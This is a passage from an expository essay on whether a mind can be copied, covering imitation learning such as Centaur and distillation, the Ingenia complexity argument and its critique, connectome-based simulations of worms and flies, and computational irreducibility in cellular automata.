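So to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If $\Delta$ includes a preference for owls, training the student on the teacher's numbers can give it some of that preference. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the step that makes its numbers more like the teacher's may be unrelated to any preference for owls.

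Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result and tested it on networks that read handwritten digits. They gave each network some spare outputs that didn't stand for any digit. A student trained only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise could identify more than half of a set of real digits.

These students did inherit something of their teachers' mechanism, because they started from the same weights. Nobody can give an artificial network the starting state of a particular human brain, so training it on a person's answers can't be expected to pass on traits unrelated to those answers. The recordings used for training would have to show those traits.

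### Models trained on human choices

The largest attempt to imitate people in psychology experiments is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, and wrote each out as text. The tasks included gambling, learning from rewards and remembering. They then adjusted Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each person's next choice.

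Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not trained on better than the specialised models that psychologists had written for nearly all of the experiments. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for those models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the psychologists' models and 56% for Llama. Llama had come close to the psychologists' models just from learning to predict text. Centaur also kept its advantage over Llama when the researchers changed the story that framed a task or the number of options.

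Critics dispute the obvious use for such a model, which is as a theory of the mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025) reported in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, in which people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always choose a particular letter. A person who understood the instruction would have obeyed it, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made in the original task. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of answers.

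Both results are compatible with Centaur's success at prediction. They are what we would expect from a student that has matched its teacher on familiar inputs, like the students that copied a network's answers on digits and then made errors on pictures of clothing. But they are strong evidence that Centaur's internal steps are not the ones people follow. A copy of the algorithm behind human memory should reach its capacity limit at about the same point as a person does.

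Centaur also imitates people in general. It predicts a person's next choice from their earlier choices in the experiment, which provide much less information than copying one individual would require.

### Imitation as a way to copy an animal or a person

In a comment on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Jacob Cannell proposed using imitation for uploading, which means copying a particular brain or mind into a computer. Byrnes argues in the post that nobody could build a working copy of a brain from its low-level parts without understanding what they do. Cannell agrees that working out all the low-level detail would take far too many resources, but thinks it's unnecessary if all we need is functional equivalence. A large record of a system's inputs and outputs indirectly encodes the structure that produced them, so a network trained on the record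 can recover some of that structure. In his view, researchers who train networks on captioned pictures are already partly distilling the vision of the people who wrote the captions.

Cannell's plan starts with mice. Researchers would put cameras and sensors on the mice and throughout their enclosure, and build a detailed simulation of the enclosure and a mouse's body. They would train a neural network to control the simulated body until it behaved like a real mouse. The simulation has to be differentiable, which means that the researchers can calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would alter the simulated mouse's movements. Once this worked, they would train a second network to predict the first one's weights from a brain scan. They could then combine scans and recordings to make later copies. Cannell says neuroscience would help in choosing the network's design but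 isn't strictly required for any of this. Byrnes replied that Justin Wood at Indiana University has done related work with chicks.

One weakness of the plan is that a mistake may put the digital mouse in a situation that no real mouse encountered, so the recordings don't show what to do next. If it makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in its first hundred. Distillation between networks can avoid this problem with on-policy distillation, the method in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, in which the student acts and the teacher evaluates each step. Researchers can run a teacher network from any point in a student's answer, but they can't put a real mouse into the exact position, with the exact memories, that the digital mouse has reached.

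Recordings also have to cover long enough periods. One of Byrnes's examples is the aversion an animal develops to a food if it feels sick a few hours after eating it. The aversion doesn't form if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. A network given only the previous ten minutes of a mouse's life couldn't predict which food the mouse would refuse.

Copying a person is also hard because there is so little data. Somebody who says 16,000 words a day would produce about 290 million words in fifty years, while large language models train on trillions. A copy would probably have to start from a model of people in general, as Centaur did, and then learn how this person differs from others. It would fill any gap in the recordings with what a typical person would do. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suspected that a language model trained on everything he had ever said could imitate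 him for a long time without thinking as he does, and asked how anyone could check that a copy had missed nothing. The difference between imitating a person and thinking like them might not matter for Cannell's purpose, which is to make safe and useful AI, but it matters a great deal to somebody who wants the copy to take her place.

### The Ingenia theorem

Some cognitive scientists argue that learning to imitate people is infeasible for any method. The best-known version of this argument is the "Ingenia theorem", which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so an algorithm for human behaviour exists. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any present or future machine learning method.

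They call her task AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and each example consists of a situation $s$ and a behaviour. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that people might display in situation $s$. She has to find a program no longer than $K$, for an algorithm $A$ that meets this condition when she draws a new situation from $\mathcal{D}$:

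$$\Pr\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]-\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}\;\ge\;\epsilon(n)$$

The number $n$ is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be humanlike. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, the fraction is 1%. The algorithm has to beat this by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, and her method has to succeed only with probability $\delta(n)$. Both can be small, provided they don't shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. This is a very low standard, but van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this can't be achieved.

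The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver draws examples, each with an input of $n$ bits and an answer of one bit, and knows that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of length at most $k$ gives the right answer every time.
- No program of length at most $k$ is right with a probability of more than $1/2+1/2^{n^{1-\delta}}$, where $\delta$ is now a constant between 0 and 1. For large $n$ this is almost exactly a half.

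In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that deciding which is intractable, on the standard assumption that efficient methods, even randomized ones, can't solve every problem in NP.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve the puzzle. The solver treats the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours, sets $K=k$, runs Dr. Ingenia's method several times, and tests each resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect short program exists, the method should eventually find one that beats chance, which it can't do if no short program beats chance.

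An example shows why this takes only modest work. If the method produces a program that is right 60% of the time, but only in one run out of a hundred, the solver could run it 500 times, test each program on 2,000 examples, and look for one that scores at least 55%. Her verdict would be right more than 99% of the time. According to the argument, nobody can have an efficient method for AI-by-Learning, because nobody can solve the puzzle efficiently.

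The paper concludes from this that any system engineers make in the next few decades will be "at best" a decoy, which will deviate from human behaviour in exponentially many situations. On this view, people who find such a system humanlike have not tested it hard enough. The paper still accepts that AI with human-level cognition is possible in principle.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy disputes the step from the puzzle to human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), he points out that van Rooij and colleagues use $\mathcal{D}$ for two different things. They introduce it as the distribution of what people do, but in the proof it is whatever distribution the puzzle supplies. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on the puzzle's data, in which case it wouldn't solve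 the puzzle and there would be no contradiction.

The proof does work if Dr. Ingenia's method has to succeed for every distribution, as in the paper's appendix. But then the theorem shows that no efficient method can learn every function from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The cryptographic results on inferring a machine from its answers show much the same thing. Human behaviour, however, is highly structured. People playing chess, for instance, nearly always follow the rules.

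Guerzhoy also argues that the same proof would lead to a false conclusion about ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show. Every step of the proof stays the same if we replace human behaviour with those labels. It would then follow that no efficient method can learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks have classified them well since 2012.

Van Rooij and colleagues suggest a possible answer in their paper. They allow that learning may be practical when situations are simple, and they distinguish tasks with a fixed set of possibilities from human cognition, which can handle endlessly many new situations. ImageNet could be a task of the first kind. But this answer doesn't repair the proof, because the theorem describes how difficulty grows with $n$ but not the value of $n$ at which learning becomes impractical. The situations people face in an ordinary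 day might fall below that value. The theorem would also still be about arbitrary distributions.

To repair the proof, somebody would have to define humanlike behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They might point to calculations people do in secret, such as those that use a memorised key. But Guerzhoy replies that nobody needs to predict these, and that learning might become easy if the data included the person's working on paper. The repaired proof would also have to account for methods whose built-in assumptions suit the data, as the design of some image networks suits photographs.

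His objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In a separate workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) restates what he thinks the proof establishes, which is that under standard assumptions, such systems can't learn some functions even though examples of them are easy to generate. The result is correct but has no particular connection to people, and Guerzhoy is right on the central point.

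The workshop paper adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms were computationally intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the claim that no feasible process can make a human-level mind. It gives less support to the idea that a system can be trained to imitate a particular mind, because evolution didn't have to match the behaviour of an existing one.

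Even if the Ingenia theorem did apply to people, it would count mainly against imitation. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, but her only information about people is examples of what they do. The theorem doesn't cover someone who can also examine a brain, or who builds a capable system without trying to make it behave like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues present it as an obstacle to human-level AI in general, but an AI could solve the same problems as people while behaving quite differently from them.

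Present systems also meet the theorem's low standard, at least in ordinary conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about $10^{47}$ ten-word replies are possible, and a person would write hardly any of them. Language models routinely produce replies that a person could have written, which is far better than chance. Critics can still find situations where the models behave in ways no person would, as Centaur did with 256 digits. These failures are good evidence that the copies are imperfect, but the theorem was supposed to rule out copies even slightly better than random.

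Part of the explanation may be that a learned model can assign probabilities to whatever it can't work out. Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, distinguishes data that some efficient process can generate from data whose probabilities an efficient process can calculate. The first kind is much broader, and learning systems manage complex data by fitting it with a model whose probabilities can be calculated efficiently. If a woman picks her lottery numbers with a secret formula, a model of her can treat the numbers as random and still predict most of what else she does that day.

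## Simulating a nervous system from its wiring

Researchers can avoid training on behaviour if they can map a nervous system's parts and simulate them. This map, called a connectome, records the neurons and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron's signals affect another. In September 2026 a consortium published the largest connectome so far, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly.

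### From tissue to a table of connections

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains how researchers usually map a nervous system's wiring. They stain the tissue with heavy metals, slice it thinly and image it with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes.

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025) ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months to map the male fly. Each microscope used an ion beam to shave a few nanometres off the tissue, imaged the fresh surface, and repeated the process. The tissue filled only 0.082 cubic millimetres, but the images contained 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres across.

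The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. Correcting these errors took about 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour for each of the 166,691 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher average, 11.2 hours per neuron, for a small sample that another group traced in a fly brain in 2018.

Other software looked for synapses and found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites. Berg and colleagues could assign 94% of the sending sites to a proofread neuron, but only 42% of the receiving sites, many of which are on thin twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron. Both ends are known for 40.1% of the connections. If the losses were random, this might not matter much, because a connection of ten synapses would typically show up as four, and a model could make every synapse two and a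 half times as strong. Uneven losses would distort the circuit in ways that no single correction could fix.

The last step is to count the synapses between each pair of neurons. The result is a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Nearly all the entries are zero.

### From the table to a running model

The matrix doesn't do anything until somebody adds a rule for how neurons behave. Most simulations use the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats a neuron as a single point with a voltage $v_i$:

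$$\tau\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-(v_i-v_{\text{rest}})+g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the input from other neurons, in millivolts, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage resets. After a short delay, each spike in neuron $j$ adds $w\,s_jA_{ij}$ to the input of neuron $i$, and this contribution then fades. The number $s_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and $w$ is the strength of one synapse.

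Suppose a neuron has a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45, and a $\tau$ of 20 milliseconds. A steady input of 6 millivolts never makes it fire, because the voltage levels off at −46. With an input of 10, the voltage reaches the threshold after $20\ln(10/3)\approx24$ milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 40 times a second. A modest error in $w$ can therefore determine whether a neuron fires at all.

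The connectome provides $A$, and software can guess the signs from how the synapses look in the images. The modeller has to get everything else from other experiments or make an assumption. A model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 shows how much that can involve:

| What the connectome leaves out | What the 2024 model assumed |
|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | One value of $w$ for the whole brain |
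| Delay at each synapse | The same everywhere |
| Each neuron's threshold and time constant | The same for every neuron |
| Activity without any input | None |
| Gap junctions (direct electrical connections) | None |
| Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin | Treated as ordinary excitation |
| Rules by which synapses change with experience | No learning |

The roundworm *C. elegans* has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel between neurons without a synapse. Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't go where they would be expected to go from the wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to signalling outside the synapses.

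### The roundworm

The roundworm was the first animal to have its connectome mapped. John White and colleagues published the map in 1986 after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed micrographs with coloured pens. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and the map lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. It combines sections from five worms.

Forty years later, no simulation reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour from its parts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can produce basic crawling. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag, with a simulated body and surroundings that send signals back to its neurons. But it includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and its makers checked just five of those individually against electrical recordings. They also adjusted the synapses until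 the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so its success isn't evidence that the wiring alone was enough.

Many of the missing numbers are hard to measure. Recording a neuron's voltage directly requires dissecting the worm and holding it still. Imaging works in a moving worm, but the neurons shift as the worm bends. One of the largest datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, recorded at fewer than two images a second. No simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed included neuropeptides.

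It also isn't clear how exact the wiring has to be. As many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both crawl, feed and learn. Connectomes alone can't show which of two explanations is right. Many synapses may not matter much, in which case a copy could leave them out. Or each worm's other properties may compensate for its particular wiring, in which case combining one worm's wiring with another's electrical properties could produce an animal that doesn't work.

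In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring the missing properties directly, by stimulating neurons and recording the others until they know how every neuron responds to its inputs. Stimulating 300 neurons one at a time is manageable, but a neuron's response to two inputs together may not be the sum of its responses to each. Stimulating all 44,850 pairs once, at one pair a minute, would take about 750 hours, and stimulating all the triples would take about 74,000 hours. Haspel and colleagues expect to need thousands of hours of experiments, so they would probably have to choose the combinations carefully, perhaps using the connectome as a guide.

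Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's activity without modelling its biology. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict at most about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that extending the predictions from about 20 time steps to 180 would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Fruit flies have several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but simulations of their wiring have had more success. Shiu and colleagues modeled about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses from a female fly's brain. They adjusted only $w$, the strength of each synapse, and set it so that when they made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

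The researchers then activated other sensory neurons in the model, silenced some neurons, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 tests. It also predicted that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments supported this.

A single adjustable number can't store the answers to 164 questions, so most of this accuracy must have come from the wiring and the signs of the synapses. This is some of the best evidence that a connectome can predict behaviour without anybody understanding the whole circuit. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, where a short path leads from the senses to a simple movement. They don't show whether the model can predict behaviour that depends on hunger, memory or what the fly did a minute ago. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that describes these results.

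Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, using the connectome to fix which types of neuron connect and with how many synapses. They then trained the network to detect motion in short films by adjusting the remaining properties, type by type. The trained network reproduced known responses of real neurons, including which direction of movement certain cells prefer. It did much worse when the researchers altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses. In this case, knowing the circuit's function supplied some of the information that the connectome lacked.

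### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest project, which joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model and Lappalainen and colleagues' visual system model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints.

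Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends information from the body to the brain and commands from the brain to the body. Virtual sugar on the legs activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The engineers then read the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, of which a real fly has more than 1,000. Two of the neurons they read control steering, another sets the walking speed, and others start grooming.

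These few neurons don't move the legs directly. They adjust separate controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals. The comparison is fair for predicting where the fly will go, but the simulated brain doesn't have to coordinate the legs. Eon acknowledges that its engineers' choice of links between neurons and movements was partly arbitrary, and that what the simulated fly sees has little effect on what it does.

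The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* gives a somewhat different account, in which Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told the magazine that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the model "is not a full blown copy of a fly."

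The feeding and grooming are the most informative parts of the demonstration because the simulated brain at least selects them, though Shiu's earlier model had already done this without a body. The walking looks more impressive in the video but is weaker evidence.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a paper, *The digital sphinx*, which the journal eLife published with its reviews in August 2026. They connected the roundworm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. Worms have no legs, so nobody expects their wiring to contain instructions for using a fly's six legs.

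Information from the fly's body goes into the worm network, and the worm's motor neurons feed into an artificial neural network that controls the legs. If $s_t$ is the information from the body at time $t$, $x_t$ is the activity of the worm network and $a_t$ is the command to the legs, then in outline

$$x_{t+1}=F(x_t,s_t),\qquad a_t=D_\theta(x_t)$$

The worm's connectome and some assumptions about its neurons determine $F$, which never changes. The researchers trained only the weights $\theta$ of the artificial network $D$, using reinforcement learning with a reward for moving like a real fly. After training, the sphinx walked realistically.

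A simple calculation shows how little $D$ might need from the worm. Walking flies move their legs in two groups of three, half a cycle apart. Suppose that two signals in the worm network rise and fall as $\sin\omega t$ and $\cos\omega t$. The artificial network can combine them to make a rhythm with any timing $\varphi$, because

$$\sin(\omega t+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,\sin\omega t+\sin\varphi\,\cos\omega t$$

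The trained component can use $\varphi=0°$ for one group of legs and 180° for the other. Any source of two such signals would work, including a worm, a fly or a pair of electronic oscillators. The sphinx may not work exactly like this, but the same problem arises whenever a flexible trained component sits between the simulated brain and the behaviour. Training can compensate for errors in the simulated brain, so the right behaviour doesn't show that the brain is a good copy.

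The reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted better evidence for the explanation. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, since all the learning happens elsewhere. One reviewer pointed out that they could have tested this by shuffling the connectome or substituting a random network, but didn't. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, the earlier paper that introduced the same simulated body, reports realistic walking and flight using an artificial network trained to mimic real flies, with no connectome. So this body can walk without a connectome, but that doesn't show whether the sphinx used something in the worm's wiring.

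Two reviewers thought the training might have found a real rhythm in the worm network and adapted it to legs, since worms crawl by bending rhythmically and flies probably walk with the help of circuits that generate a rhythm. One of them doubted that this would work as well for other behaviours, such as navigating by sight. That is a good reason not to extend the result to every behaviour, but walking is still a poor test of whether a simulation has the right brain, because the wrong brain can also supply a usable rhythm.

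The third reviewer asked the hardest question, which was how the researchers would have known the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses properly, the video might have looked the same. The reviewer wanted a test that could distinguish a meaningful model from a meaningless one from the results alone, and the paper doesn't include one.

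Predicting the effect of an intervention is a better test of a simulation than matching ordinary behaviour. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a connectome model of grooming, which Gizem Özdil and colleagues used to identify ten types of neuron that might coordinate the movements. The model predicted that activating one inhibitory type would interrupt grooming, and when the researchers did this in living flies, grooming stopped almost immediately. That prediction couldn't have come from a worm connectome, which has no counterpart to that type of neuron.

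Interventions can also make behaviour more useful as training data. Cowley and colleagues (2024) recorded 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in some of the males. When they trained their model on a fly with a silenced type, they switched off the corresponding unit. They used no neural recordings in training, but the activity of the model's units had a correlation of 35% with that of real neurons. That correlation is modest, but training on ordinary courtship alone would not have determined which unit did which job.

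### From the brain to the muscles

The male fly's connectome includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a simulation can replace some of the trained component with biological wiring. The final version appeared in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, but *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* had already described a connectome joining an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord. It found that the motor neurons of a body part mostly respond to sensory cells in the same part, and that longer connections link these local loops. Eon's fly had no nerve cord, so it lacked much of this system and used trained controllers instead.

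The male map also shows how much a small change in wiring might matter. Just under 5% of neurons in the male brain are specific to males or look different from their female counterparts, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. But males court, sing and fight in ways that females don't. A copy that got 95% of a brain's neurons right could therefore still lack some of its most important behaviour, if the errors were in the neurons that produce it.

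Within days, people had connected the new map to video games and robots. One video showed a virtual fly playing Beat Saber, a game in which players cut blocks in time to music. Its creator said the system had trained too heavily on one track to play any others, and Mineault reports that it hardly used its vision. In other projects, the training was flexible enough that the connectome didn't matter. The digital sphinx had illustrated the same weaknesses.

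A more careful attempt followed in November, at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in Washington. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026), 许 reports that Mason McGill and colleagues at Janelia connected each of a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to their sensory neurons. When they prompted the fly to walk to the left or right, neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity that resembled recordings from living flies. Activating those artificial neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn.

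This model still depends on machine learning to fill in missing properties, but there is far less room for training to produce a made-up connection between brain and legs. Comparing the model with recordings also checks it against activity inside the animal. So far the results come from a conference talk, and other researchers are waiting to try the model.

### How many neurons to record

The models that worked best combined wiring with other information. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much other information is needed, using artificial networks for which they knew the right answer. One network, the teacher, stood for the brain. A second, the student, had the same connections but had to learn the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input.

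Student networks that learned to produce the teacher network's overall output often had quite different internal activity, so knowing every connection wasn't enough to reproduce the teacher's activity. But when a student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity tended to match the teacher's in the unrecorded neurons too.

A two-neuron network shows why. Suppose both neurons receive the same input $x$ and respond with $g_1x$ and $g_2x$, and the connectome shows that the output is the sum of their responses. If the output is always $2x$, then $g_1+g_2=2$. The neurons could respond equally, or one could respond three times as strongly as the other. Recording the first neuron gives $g_1$, and $g_2$ follows without recording the second.

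In larger networks, the number of neurons researchers need to record depends mainly on the number of independent patterns in the network's activity. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is mostly a combination of 20 patterns, a small sample can reveal what all of them are doing. This is encouraging for large brains, where nobody can record every neuron. The theory also helps researchers choose which neurons to record first.

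The student had some advantages that a brain modeller lacks. It was given the exact strengths of all the connections, while the male fly's connectome has only synapse counts and identifies both ends of fewer than half the connections. The student was also the same kind of network as the teacher. If real neurons respond in ways that the model doesn't allow for, matching a few of them may not make the model accurate for the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of undisturbed activity often fail to determine a model's parameters, and recommend stimulating neurons as well.

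Stimulating neurons to measure the effect of each one on every other seems impractical in a fly, whose 140,000 neurons make about 20 billion ordered pairs. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) proposed using the connectome to choose which effects to measure, on the assumption that neurons without a direct connection rarely have much direct effect on each other. Only about 0.01% of the pairs have synapses between them, so about two million would remain. This approach would miss signals that travel outside synapses, which turned out to be common in the worm.

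### Mouse and human brains

The price of mapping has fallen a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. Multiplying that price by the number of neurons gives a rough idea of what larger brains would cost:

| | Fruit fly brain | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
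| Neurons | 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Mapping at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Images at 10 nanometres per voxel | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |

At that price, a mouse would cost about as much as a very large scientific project, and a human would be unaffordable. But the price per neuron has already fallen by a factor of 165. If it fell by another factor of 100, a mouse would cost $70 million and a human $86 billion. The estimates could also be too low, because mammals' neurons are bigger and have more complicated branches than those of a young fish, which makes each one harder to trace.

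So far, the largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. Researchers are now working towards ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. They have also imaged about one cubic millimetre of human brain, less than a millionth of the whole, but have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Better software has reduced the amount of proofreading, and compression can shrink the images up to 128-fold. Another method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can distinguish the synapses. It can also label particular proteins, so it might supply some of the information about synapses and cell types that electron microscopes miss. Researchers have also used it to give neurons molecular barcodes, which let software match separated pieces of the same cell.

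Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take about $10^{14}$ operations a second, which a single modern graphics processor can manage. But the model needs 1–2 terabytes of memory, and even a large processor has only 0.288, so the work would have to be split between at least four to seven processors that exchange signals quickly enough to keep up. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need roughly 1,300–2,600 terabytes. Researchers have already run simulations approaching that size, but these used simplified neurons and no real human wiring diagram, so they tested the computers rather than a model of a particular brain.

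Recording a brain's activity may remain harder than mapping its wiring. Mapping uses dead tissue, which can be imaged over years, but recording requires keeping the brain alive, and light and electrodes reach only part of it. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons at once, at low sampling rates and mostly near the surface. Even in the worm, nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons simultaneously.

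Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish and flies, where researchers can collect the wiring, the molecules and the activity from the same animal. The aim is to learn a rule for predicting how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins, and then apply that rule to mammals, where only the structure is available. They describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The plan also depends on a rule from a small animal carrying over to a large one. Roundworms are a poor guide because many of their neurons don't fire spikes, so flies and fish are more useful to study.

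## Why a known algorithm may have to be run to be predicted

If neuroscientists could write down exactly how every part of a brain changes from one moment to the next, they would have the brain's algorithm, which is more than an observer could learn about Turing's small program from its replies. But they might still have to run the algorithm up to tomorrow to find out what the brain will do then.

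The physicist Stephen Wolfram drew attention to this problem in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). Anyone can calculate what a physical system will do by simulating each step, but physicists can often use a shortcut. If a single planet circles a star, for example, an astronomer can calculate where it will be in a thousand years without following every orbit. Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no such shortcut, and he called systems without one computationally irreducible.

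### Rule 90 and Rule 30

His best-known examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update at the same time. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Those three colours can combine in eight ways, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 256 possible rules.

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Rule 30 is almost as simple. With 1 for black, 0 for white, ⊕ for "exactly one of these" and ∨ for "at least one of these", the two rules are

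$$\text{Rule 90: } x_i' = x_{i-1}\oplus x_{i+1}\qquad \text{Rule 30: } x_i' = x_{i-1}\oplus(x_i\vee x_{i+1})$$

Starting from a single black cell, they produce these rows, with white everywhere outside:

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

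Rule 90 has a shortcut. A black cell affects both its neighbours in the next row, and two effects on the same cell cancel. A cell is therefore black if an odd number of paths lead to it from the starting cell, where a path moves one place left or right in each row. A path that ends $x$ places to the right after $t$ rows must have moved right $k=(t+x)/2$ times. The number of these paths is the binomial coefficient $\binom{t}{k}$, so the cell's colour is

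$$\binom{t}{(t+x)/2}\bmod 2$$

If $t+x$ is odd, no path reaches the cell and it is white. We can tell whether the coefficient is odd without computing it, though it may have hundreds of digits. It is odd exactly when the binary form of $t$ has a 1 everywhere the binary form of $k$ does.

The cell 40 places to the right in row 1,000 has $k=520$. As sums of powers of two, 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8 and 520 is 512 + 8. Both parts of 520 appear in the sum for 1,000, so the cell is black. The cell two places further right has $k=521$, which is 512 + 8 + 1. The sum for 1,000 has no 1, so that cell is white. Running the rule to row 1,000 takes about a million cell updates, while the formula takes ten comparisons of binary digits for each cell.

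This works because the effects of different cells add up. In Rule 30 they don't, because $x_i\vee x_{i+1}$ equals $x_i\oplus x_{i+1}\oplus x_ix_{i+1}$, and the product makes the effect of one cell depend on the colour of the next. Nobody has found a formula for the column of cells directly below the starting cell.

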